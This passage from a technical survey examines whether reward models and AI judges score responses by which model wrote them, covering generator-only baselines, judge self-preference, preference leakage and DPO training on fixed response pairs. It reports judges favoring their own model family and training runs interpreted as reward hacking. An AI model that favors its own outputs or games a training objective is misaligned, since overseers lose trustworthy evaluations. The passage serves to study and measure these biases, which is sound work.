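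Having several people relabel the counter-prior pairs would help settle this. If they confirmed most of the original labels, a judge that kept picking the usual winner would be making real mistakes. Yang and colleagues recommend several annotators per pair for future datasets. EmoPrefer's first release did have unanimous labels from three annotators, but it can't be used to settle the question because it has only two generators, and length alone predicts its labels as well as generator identity does (both score 79.7).

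### Video benchmarks

*IsoVRBench* gives the generator-only baseline for three benchmarks of human preferences between AI-generated videos. For each test pair, the baseline picks the generator that won more often against the other in the remaining four fifths of the data. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, and that of the best of nine reward models on each benchmark.

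| Benchmark | Generators | Identity alone | VideoReward | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 80.8 |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 66.2 |

Most of the reward models did worse than a predictor that used no video input. None of them clearly beat it except on GenAI-Bench.

The comparison favors the identity predictor in one respect, because it learned the win rates from each benchmark's own labels. VBench-2.0 includes two generators, Sora and HunyuanVideo, that were not in VideoReward's training data. VideoReward's scores gave both lower win rates than people did (48% against 62% for Sora, and 41% against 48% for HunyuanVideo). They gave the two generators that were in the training data higher win rates than people did (71% against 65% for Kling, and 41% against 28% for CogVideo). This would fit a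 reward model that had memorized a ranking of generators, but with only four generators, the pattern has a one in eight chance of arising by luck. *CHARM* (2025) describes text reward models that also overrate certain generators relative to their Chatbot Arena ratings.

The method works unchanged on text, since the baseline needs only the labels and the generators' names. The first condition for a shortcut also holds for text, because classifiers recognize text generators at least as reliably as any reward model would need to. The figures of 74% to 78% don't apply to text, as they depend on how unequal the generators are. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the generators' win rates range from 16.8% to 80.9%. A text dataset's baseline can be anywhere from about 50% to 100%, the value for fixed pairs.

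### Text datasets

No published study appears to report a generator-only baseline for UltraFeedback. It would be easy to compute, because the dataset records which model wrote each response. Its 17 models can be paired in 136 ways, so taking two responses per prompt would give an average of about 470 response pairs for every two models.

The closest figure for Chatbot Arena comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of whether voters became stricter over time. The higher-rated model won 66.7% of 646,299 votes that had a winner. The study left out pairings with ratings less than 20 points apart, in which the higher-rated model should win less than 53% of the time. Including those votes would lower the figure to about 64%. The ratings came partly from the same votes, but with so many votes this probably makes little difference.

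Compar:IA gives a similar result. Zilinskas and colleagues' statistical model matched 63.5% of the votes using the generators' identities and formatting, and 64.2% after they added length and language features. These figures are for the votes used to fit the model, so accuracy on new votes would probably be slightly lower.

Some reward models predict human preferences about as accurately as these identity-based predictors. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports accuracies of 66.6% for Athene-RM-70B and 62.4% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. But those tests used different response pairs, so the similarity doesn't show that the reward models learned little beyond which model wrote each response. A proper comparison would test both on the same pairs.

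An overall baseline can also understate how much the source reveals about the labels, because a model may be strong on some prompts and weak on others. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read a prompt and estimate how strong each of 130 models would be on it, without seeing any responses. On 41,507 held-out Arena comparisons, one fixed score per model reduced the prediction loss only slightly compared with a coin flip. Letting the scores depend on the prompt gave a further reduction several times as large. A reward model also reads the prompt, so an auditor should compute the baseline for each kind of prompt as well as for the whole dataset.

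### Searching for surface features

The style-only classifier in step 4 can use only the features someone thought to include. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for features. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "the response has more than 300 words". UNMASK runs every pattern on the whole dataset, keeps those associated with a label, and tests them again on separate data.

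Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search separately on each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives one of the strongest patterns for each of four subsets. An odds ratio of 6 means the odds of the stated label are six times as high when the pattern is present as when it is absent.

| Subset | Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
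| Safety | An apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.8 |

In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. The subset may still contain surface cues that the search missed or couldn't express as simple rules.

The search doesn't track which generator wrote a response. A stock phrase like the one in the math subset could be one generator's habit, but only the table of win rates could confirm that the habit matters. Some of the patterns are also part of a good answer. The right response to a request for private information is often a refusal, and refusals often contain an apology.

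Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model uses these patterns. In experiments with a movie-review classifier, they found words that strongly predicted whether a review was positive. They could edit out 13 of these patterns without changing the meaning of the text, and none of the removals significantly changed the classifier's predictions. A strong association in a dataset is therefore a reason to test a reward model, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern.

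### Telling a shortcut from a real difference in quality

A high baseline may mean that some generators write better responses than others. If generator A's responses are better than generator C's in 90% of pairs, perfect labels will give a baseline of 90% for that pairing.

Some of the difference in quality between generators is real. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a language model to score the factual accuracy of responses from Chatbot Arena. More capable models were more accurate on average, but most of the variation was between responses from the same model. Knowing which model wrote a response therefore helps predict its quality, but is a poor substitute for checking the response.

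Adjusting for style doesn't necessarily make labels a better measure of quality. On Compar:IA, models that use more formatting tend to have higher ratings (correlation 0.60). Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ratings for formatting and compared both versions with seven benchmarks of ability. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven than the original did, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The votes alone don't establish whether good models format more because it makes their answers clearer, or whether voters just like formatting.

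The first four of the six steps can't separate the two explanations, because deserved and undeserved advantages produce the same win rates and associations with style. Comparing a reward model's overall accuracy with the baseline doesn't help either. Counter-prior pairs can separate them if their labels are reliable.

Pairs from a single generator give a cleaner test because knowing the source can't help. Most pairs in *IsoVRBench* are like this, with one property of a video changed and everything else kept as similar as possible. One reward model, UnifiedReward-Flex-9B, was right on 88.2% of pairs when a weaker generator had made the worse video. When the worse video was a copy of the better one with its segments in the wrong order, the model was right on only 47.7%, while people were right every time. The model may be unable to perceive the order of frames, so this doesn't prove that it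 relied on the source in the first test. But it does show that a model can be accurate across generators and still miss an obvious defect. For text, an equivalent test would insert a factual error into a response and leave the rest unchanged.

A developer who can't tell the explanations apart can still lower the baseline by balancing the winners within each pairing, as Yang and colleagues recommend. In the three-generator example, this means keeping 10 wins per generator between A and C, 30 per generator between A and B, and all 100 pairs between B and C. The baseline falls to 50%, but only 180 of the 300 pairs remain. Annotation errors also make up a larger share of the remaining pairs, because balancing keeps every pair that the usual winner lost and discards only pairs that it won.

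Pairing models of similar strength from the start avoids discarding labeled data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) divided UltraFeedback's models into strong, middling and weak groups and trained on pairs from one group at a time. Overall performance differed little between the groups, so useful preference pairs don't seem to require responses from the strongest models.

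## Testing whether a trained reward model scores by source

A dataset audit can show that a reward model could have learned a shortcut, but possible labeling errors make it hard to tell whether it did, as with EmoPrefer's trained judges. Testing the finished reward model avoids this problem because the tests only need responses to score, not preference labels.

### Equally correct responses from different generators

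The most direct test uses prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and compares the scores of responses to the same prompt that reach the right answer. Scores can't be compared across prompts because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix how high one prompt's scores are relative to another's. In this invented example, generators A and B both solve four problems, and the last column shows the score of an incorrect response from A to the same problem.

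| Problem | A, correct | B, correct | A, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Average | 4.40 | 3.65 | 3.78 |

A's correct responses score 0.75 points higher than B's on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap corresponds to a 68% predicted chance that people would prefer A's response, since σ(0.75) ≈ 0.68. The gap between A's correct and incorrect responses is smaller, about 0.63 points, so A's incorrect response outscores B's correct one on three of the four problems. A benchmark that used only A's responses would not reveal this and would give the reward model 100% accuracy.

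A real test would need hundreds of problems, and even then it couldn't rule out that A's responses are better in some way other than correctness, such as how clearly they explain the steps.

Incorrect responses can serve as a check too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes one for language models that judge responses, including their own. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept its own wrong answer by mistake. The paper therefore compares how often the judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts equally wrong answers from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

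### Several reward models, the same responses

If model A's responses are better, most competent reward models should score them higher. If one reward model favors A much more than the others do, quality is an unlikely explanation.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in an appendix to *RewardBench 2*. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, its base model, to output a score instead of text. Malik and colleagues grouped reward models by whether they were built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen, and had them rank eight generators' responses to each of 977 prompts. They compared ranks rather than scores because different reward models use different scales. Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model, or from close relatives, slightly higher than the other groups did, and the difference was statistically significant.

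The effect also persisted when Malik and colleagues separately analyzed reward models trained on Tulu's preference data and those trained on the Skywork dataset, so the base model seems to matter independently of the training data. The training data mattered too, because reward models trained on the Tulu data ranked Tulu's responses higher than the Skywork-trained models did. The Tulu data includes responses by a Tulu model, so these reward models may have learned to favor a source they had seen in training. But the developers also used this data to train a later Tulu model to write the kind of responses that were labeled as better. A reward model trained on those labels could score the later model's responses highly without identifying their source.

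The base model also affects how useful a reward model is. In another experiment, Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which rewards a language model for responses that a reward model scores highly. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Its average rose to between 59.5 and 60.7 with each of nine Tulu-based reward models, but only to between 54.5 and 56.4 with three Llama-based ones, even though those had scored higher on the benchmark. A uniform bonus for Tulu's style can't explain the difference, because every response came from the Tulu model and would have received the same bonus.

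### Judges that favor related models

Judges present the same problem as reward models, and researchers have studied them in more detail. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines judges related to a student's teacher, the model whose outputs the student was trained on. The judge and teacher may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to the same family. Preference leakage occurs when this relationship inflates the scores the judge gives the student.

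In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B (the teachers) each responded to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two base models on each teacher's responses, then had the teachers judge contests between the resulting students. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both contestants' teachers. If each student wins 60% of contests with its own teacher and 40% with the other, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The table gives the scores in percent, averaged over two benchmarks.

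| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Since both judges see the same students' responses, a difference in quality alone can't produce these scores. However, all the large scores involve Gemini, so the main result may reflect Gemini's preferences more than those of judges in general. A model's preferences probably also shape how it writes, so Gemini could favor its student for traits it would value in any response. Li and colleagues found that the bias grew with the share of the teacher's responses in the training data and was stronger on subjective questions.

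*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a simpler comparison can mislead. Judges from four model families compared responses from the same families, and no judge saw its own text. A response gets 100% support for a win, 50% for a tie and 0% for a loss.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Its judge's average support for other families |
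|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 48.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 50.1 |

With the responses held fixed, as in the first two columns, every family got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge. Comparing the first and last columns exaggerates the Qwen judge's bias and hides the Yi judge's, because the other judges also liked Qwen's responses and disliked Yi's. Judges' preference for their own family didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. Position was a bigger problem, because judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places.

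Other recent results are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly more lenient toward models from their own family, but adjusting for this hardly changed the ranking. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers favored their own. They evidently didn't need to be told who wrote each answer, since telling them reduced the effect by about 8%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference in blind judging, but its judges scored selections that models had made rather than prose they had written, which leaves little style to recognize. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score whether or not the label was true. The results of these last two papers are compatible if judges favor their own output only when the text or a label gives them a cue.

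Comparing judges or reward models with each other cannot reveal a bias they all share. On a different task, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that which model generated a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in judges' scores, although the judges only slightly preferred models from their own family. Reward models trained on similar data could likewise all favor the model whose responses usually win.

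### Correlating reward with how typical a text is

Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for same-family responses. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges gave tokens in same-family responses about twice the probability they gave tokens in other responses. Adding familiarity to the statistical model cut the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference.

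Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a similar measure to test reward models. They first computed a response's average log-probability per byte under a generator m:

s_m = log P_m(y|x) / (number of bytes in y).

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes generators that split text differently comparable. Since some text is easy for any model to predict, they then subtracted the median of the same measure over the other generators on their list:

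Δ_m = s_m − median of the others.

Suppose one response has −0.50 under Qwen and a median of −0.56 under the other models, while a second has −0.30 under Qwen and a median of −0.28 under the others. Qwen predicts the second response better, but the first is more typical of Qwen because its Δ is 0.06, compared with −0.02 for the second.

Fein and colleagues computed typicality for ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 4,800 responses written by 24 models, with one chosen and one rejected response for each of 2,400 prompts. They then calculated the rank correlation between typicality and the scores of five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and were trained with the same method on different base models. The other two are a Llama-based model from AllenAI and an older model built on the encoder DeBERTa. The table shows results for six of the ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

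| Typical of | Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B) | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
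| Llama 2 7B | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Ignoring signs, each reward model's correlation between reward rank and typicality averages between 0.08 and 0.12 over the ten generators. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in reward ranks associated with typicality, which is about 1% on average. Fein and colleagues report 4% to 16% for individual generators, based on correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, but these are the strongest cases, as only 7 of the 50 correlations reach 0.2.

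If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.1 means that the more typical of two random responses gets the higher score about 53% of the time. The largest correlation, 0.37, raises that to about 63%.

The reward models don't seem to favor their own base models. All five have their highest correlation with Qwen2.5 7B, which isn't the base of any of them. Of the three Skywork models, only the one built on Qwen3 0.6B has a negative correlation with Qwen3 0.6B. Malik and colleagues tested other reward models and ranked actual responses from each generator, so these results don't contradict theirs, but they suggest that reward models don't always favor their base model.

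Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up these styles from their training data. The DeBERTa model can't have learned Qwen2.5's style from Qwen2.5's own text, because it dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024. The correlation of 0.18 must come from something else, such as habits that Qwen2.5 shares with older models or the quality of Qwen-like responses. The test doesn't control for quality, so the newer reward models may also be right to give lower scores to text that resembles the much older Llama 2.

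The correlations also mix responses to different prompts. If Qwen were good at predicting code and a reward model gave high scores to responses to coding prompts, typicality and reward would correlate even if the reward model ignored style. Fein and colleagues' results on length show how large this effect can be. On one set of prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length was 0.32 across all responses but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. Repeating the typicality test on equally correct responses to the same prompt would remove the prompt effect and much of the quality effect.

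### Changing the style and keeping the content

An auditor can also edit a response and see whether its score changes. For pairs, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit the chosen response c into a version c′, leave the rejected response d alone, and compare the margins

m = r(x, c) − r(x, d) and m′ = r(x, c′) − r(x, d).

A large change in the margin means the reward model is sensitive to the edit, and a negative m′ means it now scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. For example, if the margin falls from 1.2 to −0.3, it has changed by 1.5 points and the ranking of the two responses has reversed.

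Fein and colleagues' length experiment shows how strongly style can affect a reward model's scores. Llama 3.1 8B wrote correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, then expanded the correct ones from about 171 words to 477. AllenAI's reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one 81.2% of the time before the expansion and 56.2% after it. The rates for the three Skywork models fell by 7.5 to 13.9 percentage points, while DeBERTa's rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. The newer models' developers had tried to remove a preference for long responses and seem to have overcorrected. Because one generator wrote every solution, the experiment doesn't test whether the models score by source.

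Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic edits may remove useful information or miss some of the targeted cues. Removing headings can make a response harder to read, in which case it deserves a lower score. A reward model whose scores don't change after such edits may still detect the source from word choice, since classifiers can easily do this on text without formatting.

The clearest contrary result comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,830 response pairs. In each pair, the chosen response meets a particular user's needs and the rejected one avoids them. Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B paraphrase every response, then scored the originals and the paraphrases with six reward models. Accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, and they concluded that reward models don't rely on superficial cues.

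Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in every pair, so knowing the source could not have helped to pick the chosen one, and paraphrasing had no source advantage to remove. The result would be the same for a reward model whose scores don't depend on the source and for one that scores Gemini's responses much higher than those of other models.

The stable accuracy is also weaker evidence about style in general than it looks. Accuracy could stay the same even if many individual verdicts changed, as long as the changes cancelled out. Classifiers trained only on function words or on simple counts, such as sentence length, picked out the chosen responses with 61% to 65% accuracy, while the reward models scored 60% to 68% on the original pairs. The classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own data, but the accuracies are close enough that style could contribute to the reward models'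 verdicts.

A paraphrase test could check for scoring by source if generators A and B wrote each pair of responses and a third model rewrote both. Suppose the reward model scored A's responses 0.75 points higher than B's equally correct ones before rewriting, but only 0.2 points higher afterward. Most of the gap would then have depended on wording and layout, although the rewriting might also have made A's explanations less clear. If the gap stayed at 0.75, the reward model could still be scoring by source, because classifiers can often identify which model wrote the original response from a paraphrase.

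## What happens to models trained on pairs from different generators

A reward model that scores by source matters mainly because developers use it to train a language model. Most experiments on the subject skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs with DPO, and their results conflict. In some, fixed pairs barely improved models or left them less safe. In others, they worked as well as pairs labeled by an AI judge.

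### The score that fits fixed pairs best

Suppose that generator C writes every chosen response and generator R every rejected one, and write C(y) and R(y) for the probabilities they give to response y. If someone sees the two responses y₁ and y₂ in random order, the probability that y₁ is the chosen one is

C(y₁)R(y₂) / [C(y₁)R(y₂) + C(y₂)R(y₁)].

This equals σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), the Bradley-Terry formula, if

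r(y) = log C(y) − log R(y).

The score that minimizes the loss therefore measures only how much more likely C was than R to write the response. The best possible source classifier makes the same comparison. Quality raises the score only to the extent that C writes good responses more often than R does.

In DPO, β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] takes the place of the score, so the ideal trained model is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × [C(y)/R(y)]^(1/β).

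Suppose the toy generator that opens with "Certainly" 70% of the time writes the chosen responses, and the one that does so 40% of the time writes the rejected ones. Both otherwise open with "Sure", and the model in training starts out using each word half the time. With β = 1, its rate of "Certainly" would rise to 78%, higher than either generator's. With β = 0.5, it would rise to 92%. Real training stops well short of this limit, but the formula shows how a model can come to use a feature more than either generator does. For example, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three headings over two, and it began writing 81.

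### Safety training with stronger models' responses

Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of building pairs, using six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts.

With general prompts, each model's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning varied by at most two points across the choices of pairs. A few larger changes on individual benchmarks cancelled out in the average. Compared with training on the original dataset, training Mistral 7B v0.3 on pairs of GPT-4o's responses and its own lowered its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 47% to 37%, but raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 39% to 50%.

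The differences were large with safety prompts. Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, counting a 5 as a successful attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decided the label | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
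| Human-preferred, from an existing dataset | Model's own | Source | 56.5 | 31–69 |
| Larger open model's | Model's own | Source | 54.8 | 33–69 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | Source | 53.8 | 30–66 |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| Human-preferred, from an existing dataset | Human-rejected, from the same dataset | People | 25.7 | 4–41 |
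| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | Reward model | 22.2 | 4–39 |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | Reward model | 14.3 | 1–29 |

To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each dataset to separate chosen from rejected responses. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the models' own almost perfectly, but its scores overlapped considerably when both responses came from the same model. Across all the datasets, attacks succeeded least often when separability was moderate. They think a model can fit very separable pairs by learning superficial differences, which would also explain why DPO loss fell rapidly on the GPT-4o pairs. When the responses are nearly inseparable, the labels may contain too little information about safety or contradict each other.

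But the classifier can't show which differences the models learned, and the table suggests another explanation. A person or a reward model compared the two responses in four of the datasets, but nobody did in the three worst. The clearest evidence comes from the two datasets that share the same human-preferred responses. Replacing the human-rejected response with the model's own more than doubled the success rate of attacks. The models had already had some safety training, so their own responses may often have been safer than the chosen ones. If so, DPO would have taught them to refuse less.

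Using the reward model to label the GPT-4o pairs too would help separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues describe such a variant, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it.

Three simpler explanations were tested on the pairs with human-preferred and self-written responses, where the success rate was initially 51%. The rate was 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, changes of this size could be due to chance. Length and format are therefore unlikely to fully explain the result, but many cues to the source would have remained after these edits, since word choice alone is usually enough to identify a chat model.

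The advantage of self-written pairs over a judged pool also depends on how attack success is measured. By a second measure in the same study, based on stock refusal phrases, attacks succeeded 36% of the time after training on the pool of eleven models and 54% after training on self-written pairs. The three datasets labeled by source still had the worst results, at 77% to 86%.

### Fixed pairs against a judged pool

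Curci and colleagues studied general ability instead of safety. They trained models on the OLMo 2 1B preference dataset, which has a judged pool of responses, and on their fixed-pair versions of it. Each training run used 1,000 batches of 128 pairs.

The table shows the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points. The OLMo figures cover four benchmarks and the others seven. The last column shows results for the pool of nine generators without a judge.

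| Trained model | Judged pool | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of five fixed pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | +0.46 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
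| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – | – |

The judged pool did better than the Qwen3 pair for all seven models. For OLMo 2 1B, even the best of the five fixed pairs added only 0.67 points.

The models nevertheless fit the fixed pairs better. Curci and colleagues tracked reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which DPO's implicit score is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. It was about 27% higher with fixed pairs than with the judged pool. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model gets better at the training objective without getting better at the task. This assumes that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses was the same in both datasets and so can't explain the extra accuracy. That assumption is doubtful, because different models wrote the two sets of responses. A judge's inconsistent decisions are also hard to fit, whatever the model is learning.

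Curci and colleagues' style-only classifiers did well on mathematics problems using formatting alone, which shows that a shortcut was available. But the researchers didn't remove the formatting features and retrain, because they considered this impractical when the relevant features vary from topic to topic.

The researchers instead varied the number of generators. Models trained on the nine-generator pool scored well below those trained on the judged pool, and most of their gains over the average fixed pair came from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Across the other six benchmarks combined, two models did better with nine generators than with fixed pairs, and two did worse. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks used to sort the generators into tiers, so the chosen responses may simply have followed instructions better.

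A cleaner test of diversity mixed the generators from the five fixed pairs, always drawing the chosen response from one group and the rejected response from another. The results differed from the fixed-pair average by −0.04 to +0.39 points. Mixing more models helped a little at most, as long as no generator appeared on both sides.

### Where fixed pairs work

Geng and colleagues got much better results from fixed pairs. Their main experiment started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model with instruction tuning but no preference training, which averaged 57.2% on eleven benchmarks. The chosen responses came from Qwen2.5 3B, which averaged only slightly higher at 57.5%, and the rejected ones came from Qwen2.5 1.5B, which averaged 45.8%. Training on these pairs raised the average by about six points, as did training on the original judged pool.

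The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark relies on an AI judge that might reward style. With that benchmark excluded, training on either dataset still raises the average from 61.7% to 66.1%, so the success of fixed pairs doesn't depend on that judge. The result also held for a second model, OLMo 2 7B, which rose from 50.0% to 55.0% with the Qwen pair and to 54.8% with its own judged dataset.

The effect of training also depends on which model's responses are labeled as preferred. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses over those of Llama 3.2 3B, its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9% to 64.3%. When they reversed the labels, the average fell from 63.9% to 63.2%, so preference training in general doesn't account for the gain.

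*Olmo 3* reports larger-scale results for reasoning models trained on pairs of responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. DPO improved the 32B Olmo model on 14 of 17 measures, by two points on average, and the 7B model on 11 of 17, by about the same amount. The larger model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2% to 70.7%. These results compare the models before and after DPO, so they don't show how the models would have done with a judged pool.

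The studies come closest to agreeing on instruction following. IFEval scores fell from 83.9% to 80.6% for the Olmo 32B model and by two points for the 7B one. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, OLMo 2 1B gained 7.8 points on IFEval with the judged pool and lost an average of 0.3 with fixed pairs. Tülu improved from 71.3% to 78.6% with Geng's pairs, but it improved slightly more with the judged pool, to 80.4%.

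### Scale, starting point and training settings

The size of the trained model alone can't explain why Curci and Geng got different results. Curci and colleagues saw fixed pairs fail on a 1B model and also on 7B models, which are close in size to those Geng and colleagues used.

The starting point may matter more. Curci's larger models were finished chat models with less room to improve, and even the judged pool added only 0.5 to 1.8 points to the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Like Geng's main models, OLMo 2 1B had only been instruction-tuned, but it was much smaller. None of Curci's models matched Geng's in both size and starting point.

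The generators also differed. Curci and colleagues never tried Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B, Geng's most successful pair, and they averaged over five pairs, whereas Geng and colleagues highlighted their best. Geng and colleagues also searched over learning rates, values of β and dataset sizes, then reported the best of five runs with different random seeds. The Tülu developers had also chosen among seeds, so picking the best run didn't necessarily favor fixed pairs over the judged pool, but it does make the gains look larger than those of a typical run.

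Training on fixed pairs seems to be unusually sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Curci and colleagues found that a rate of 10⁻⁶ often seriously damaged models trained this way, so they added lower rates to their search. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and three passes over the data for every dataset.

A proof by Geng and colleagues suggests why the amount of training could matter so much. They treat each model as a direction in a space with many dimensions, where accuracy depends only on the angle between the model and the correct direction. With a simplified preference loss, every step moves the student by a multiple of

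v = θ_c − θ_r,

the difference between the directions of the chosen and rejected teachers, each scaled to length 1. Whatever the teachers share cancels out. What remains is the difference in quality plus any other difference between them. The theorem says that the student improves at first unless the irrelevant part of v reinforces errors it already makes, which is unlikely for randomly drawn teachers in many dimensions.

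However, the irrelevant part builds up with training. In this invented example, the three coordinates stand for quality, the student's existing errors, and source style. The student starts at (0.8, 0.6, 0), and v is (0.2, 0, 0.3).

| Multiples of v added | Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 79.5% |
| 1 | (1.0, 0.6, 0.3) | 81.2% |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.6, 0.6) | 80.4% |
| 4 | (1.6, 0.6, 1.2) | 77.8% |

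The fixed pair seems to help after one step and hurt after four, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on when they stopped training. DPO on a real language model is more complicated, and nobody has shown that training length explains the difference between the two sets of results. Training the same model on the same fixed pairs for different lengths of time would be a simple way to check.

### Distance, labels and length

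Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn safety best from text close to what they would write themselves, but closeness alone doesn't explain the results well. Their self-written pairs did have the best results by their main measure. But the human-labelled pairs, which contained none of the trained model's text, worked much better than pairs in which the rejected response was the model's own. Geng's successful pairs didn't contain the trained model's text either.

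Distance may still matter when both generators are far stronger than the student. Geng and colleagues found that training Tülu on responses from Qwen2.5 72B paired with responses from the 32B or 14B version made it worse, and that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. They suspect the student was learning to avoid responses better than its own.

Label quality made little difference in Geng's data. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs from Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B, the trained model averaged 62.9%, compared with 63.4% for labels based on size. GPT-4o disagreed with the size rule on about a fifth of the pairs, so its labels followed the source less closely, yet the model didn't improve. This is some evidence against a strong effect of source. Curci's comparison changed both the responses and the labelling method, and no judge relabelled the fixed pairs, so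 some of the judged pool's advantage could come from better labels.

Differences in length between chosen and rejected responses can't explain either the failures or the successes in general. Two of Curci's fixed pairs, both from the OLMo 2 family, had almost no typical difference in length, but they still fell well short of the judged pool for four of the five models trained on them. On OLMo 2 1B, they did worse than the Qwen3 pairs, in which the chosen response was usually longer. In Geng's best dataset, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average, at 709 tokens against 777.

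### Traits that spread without visible examples

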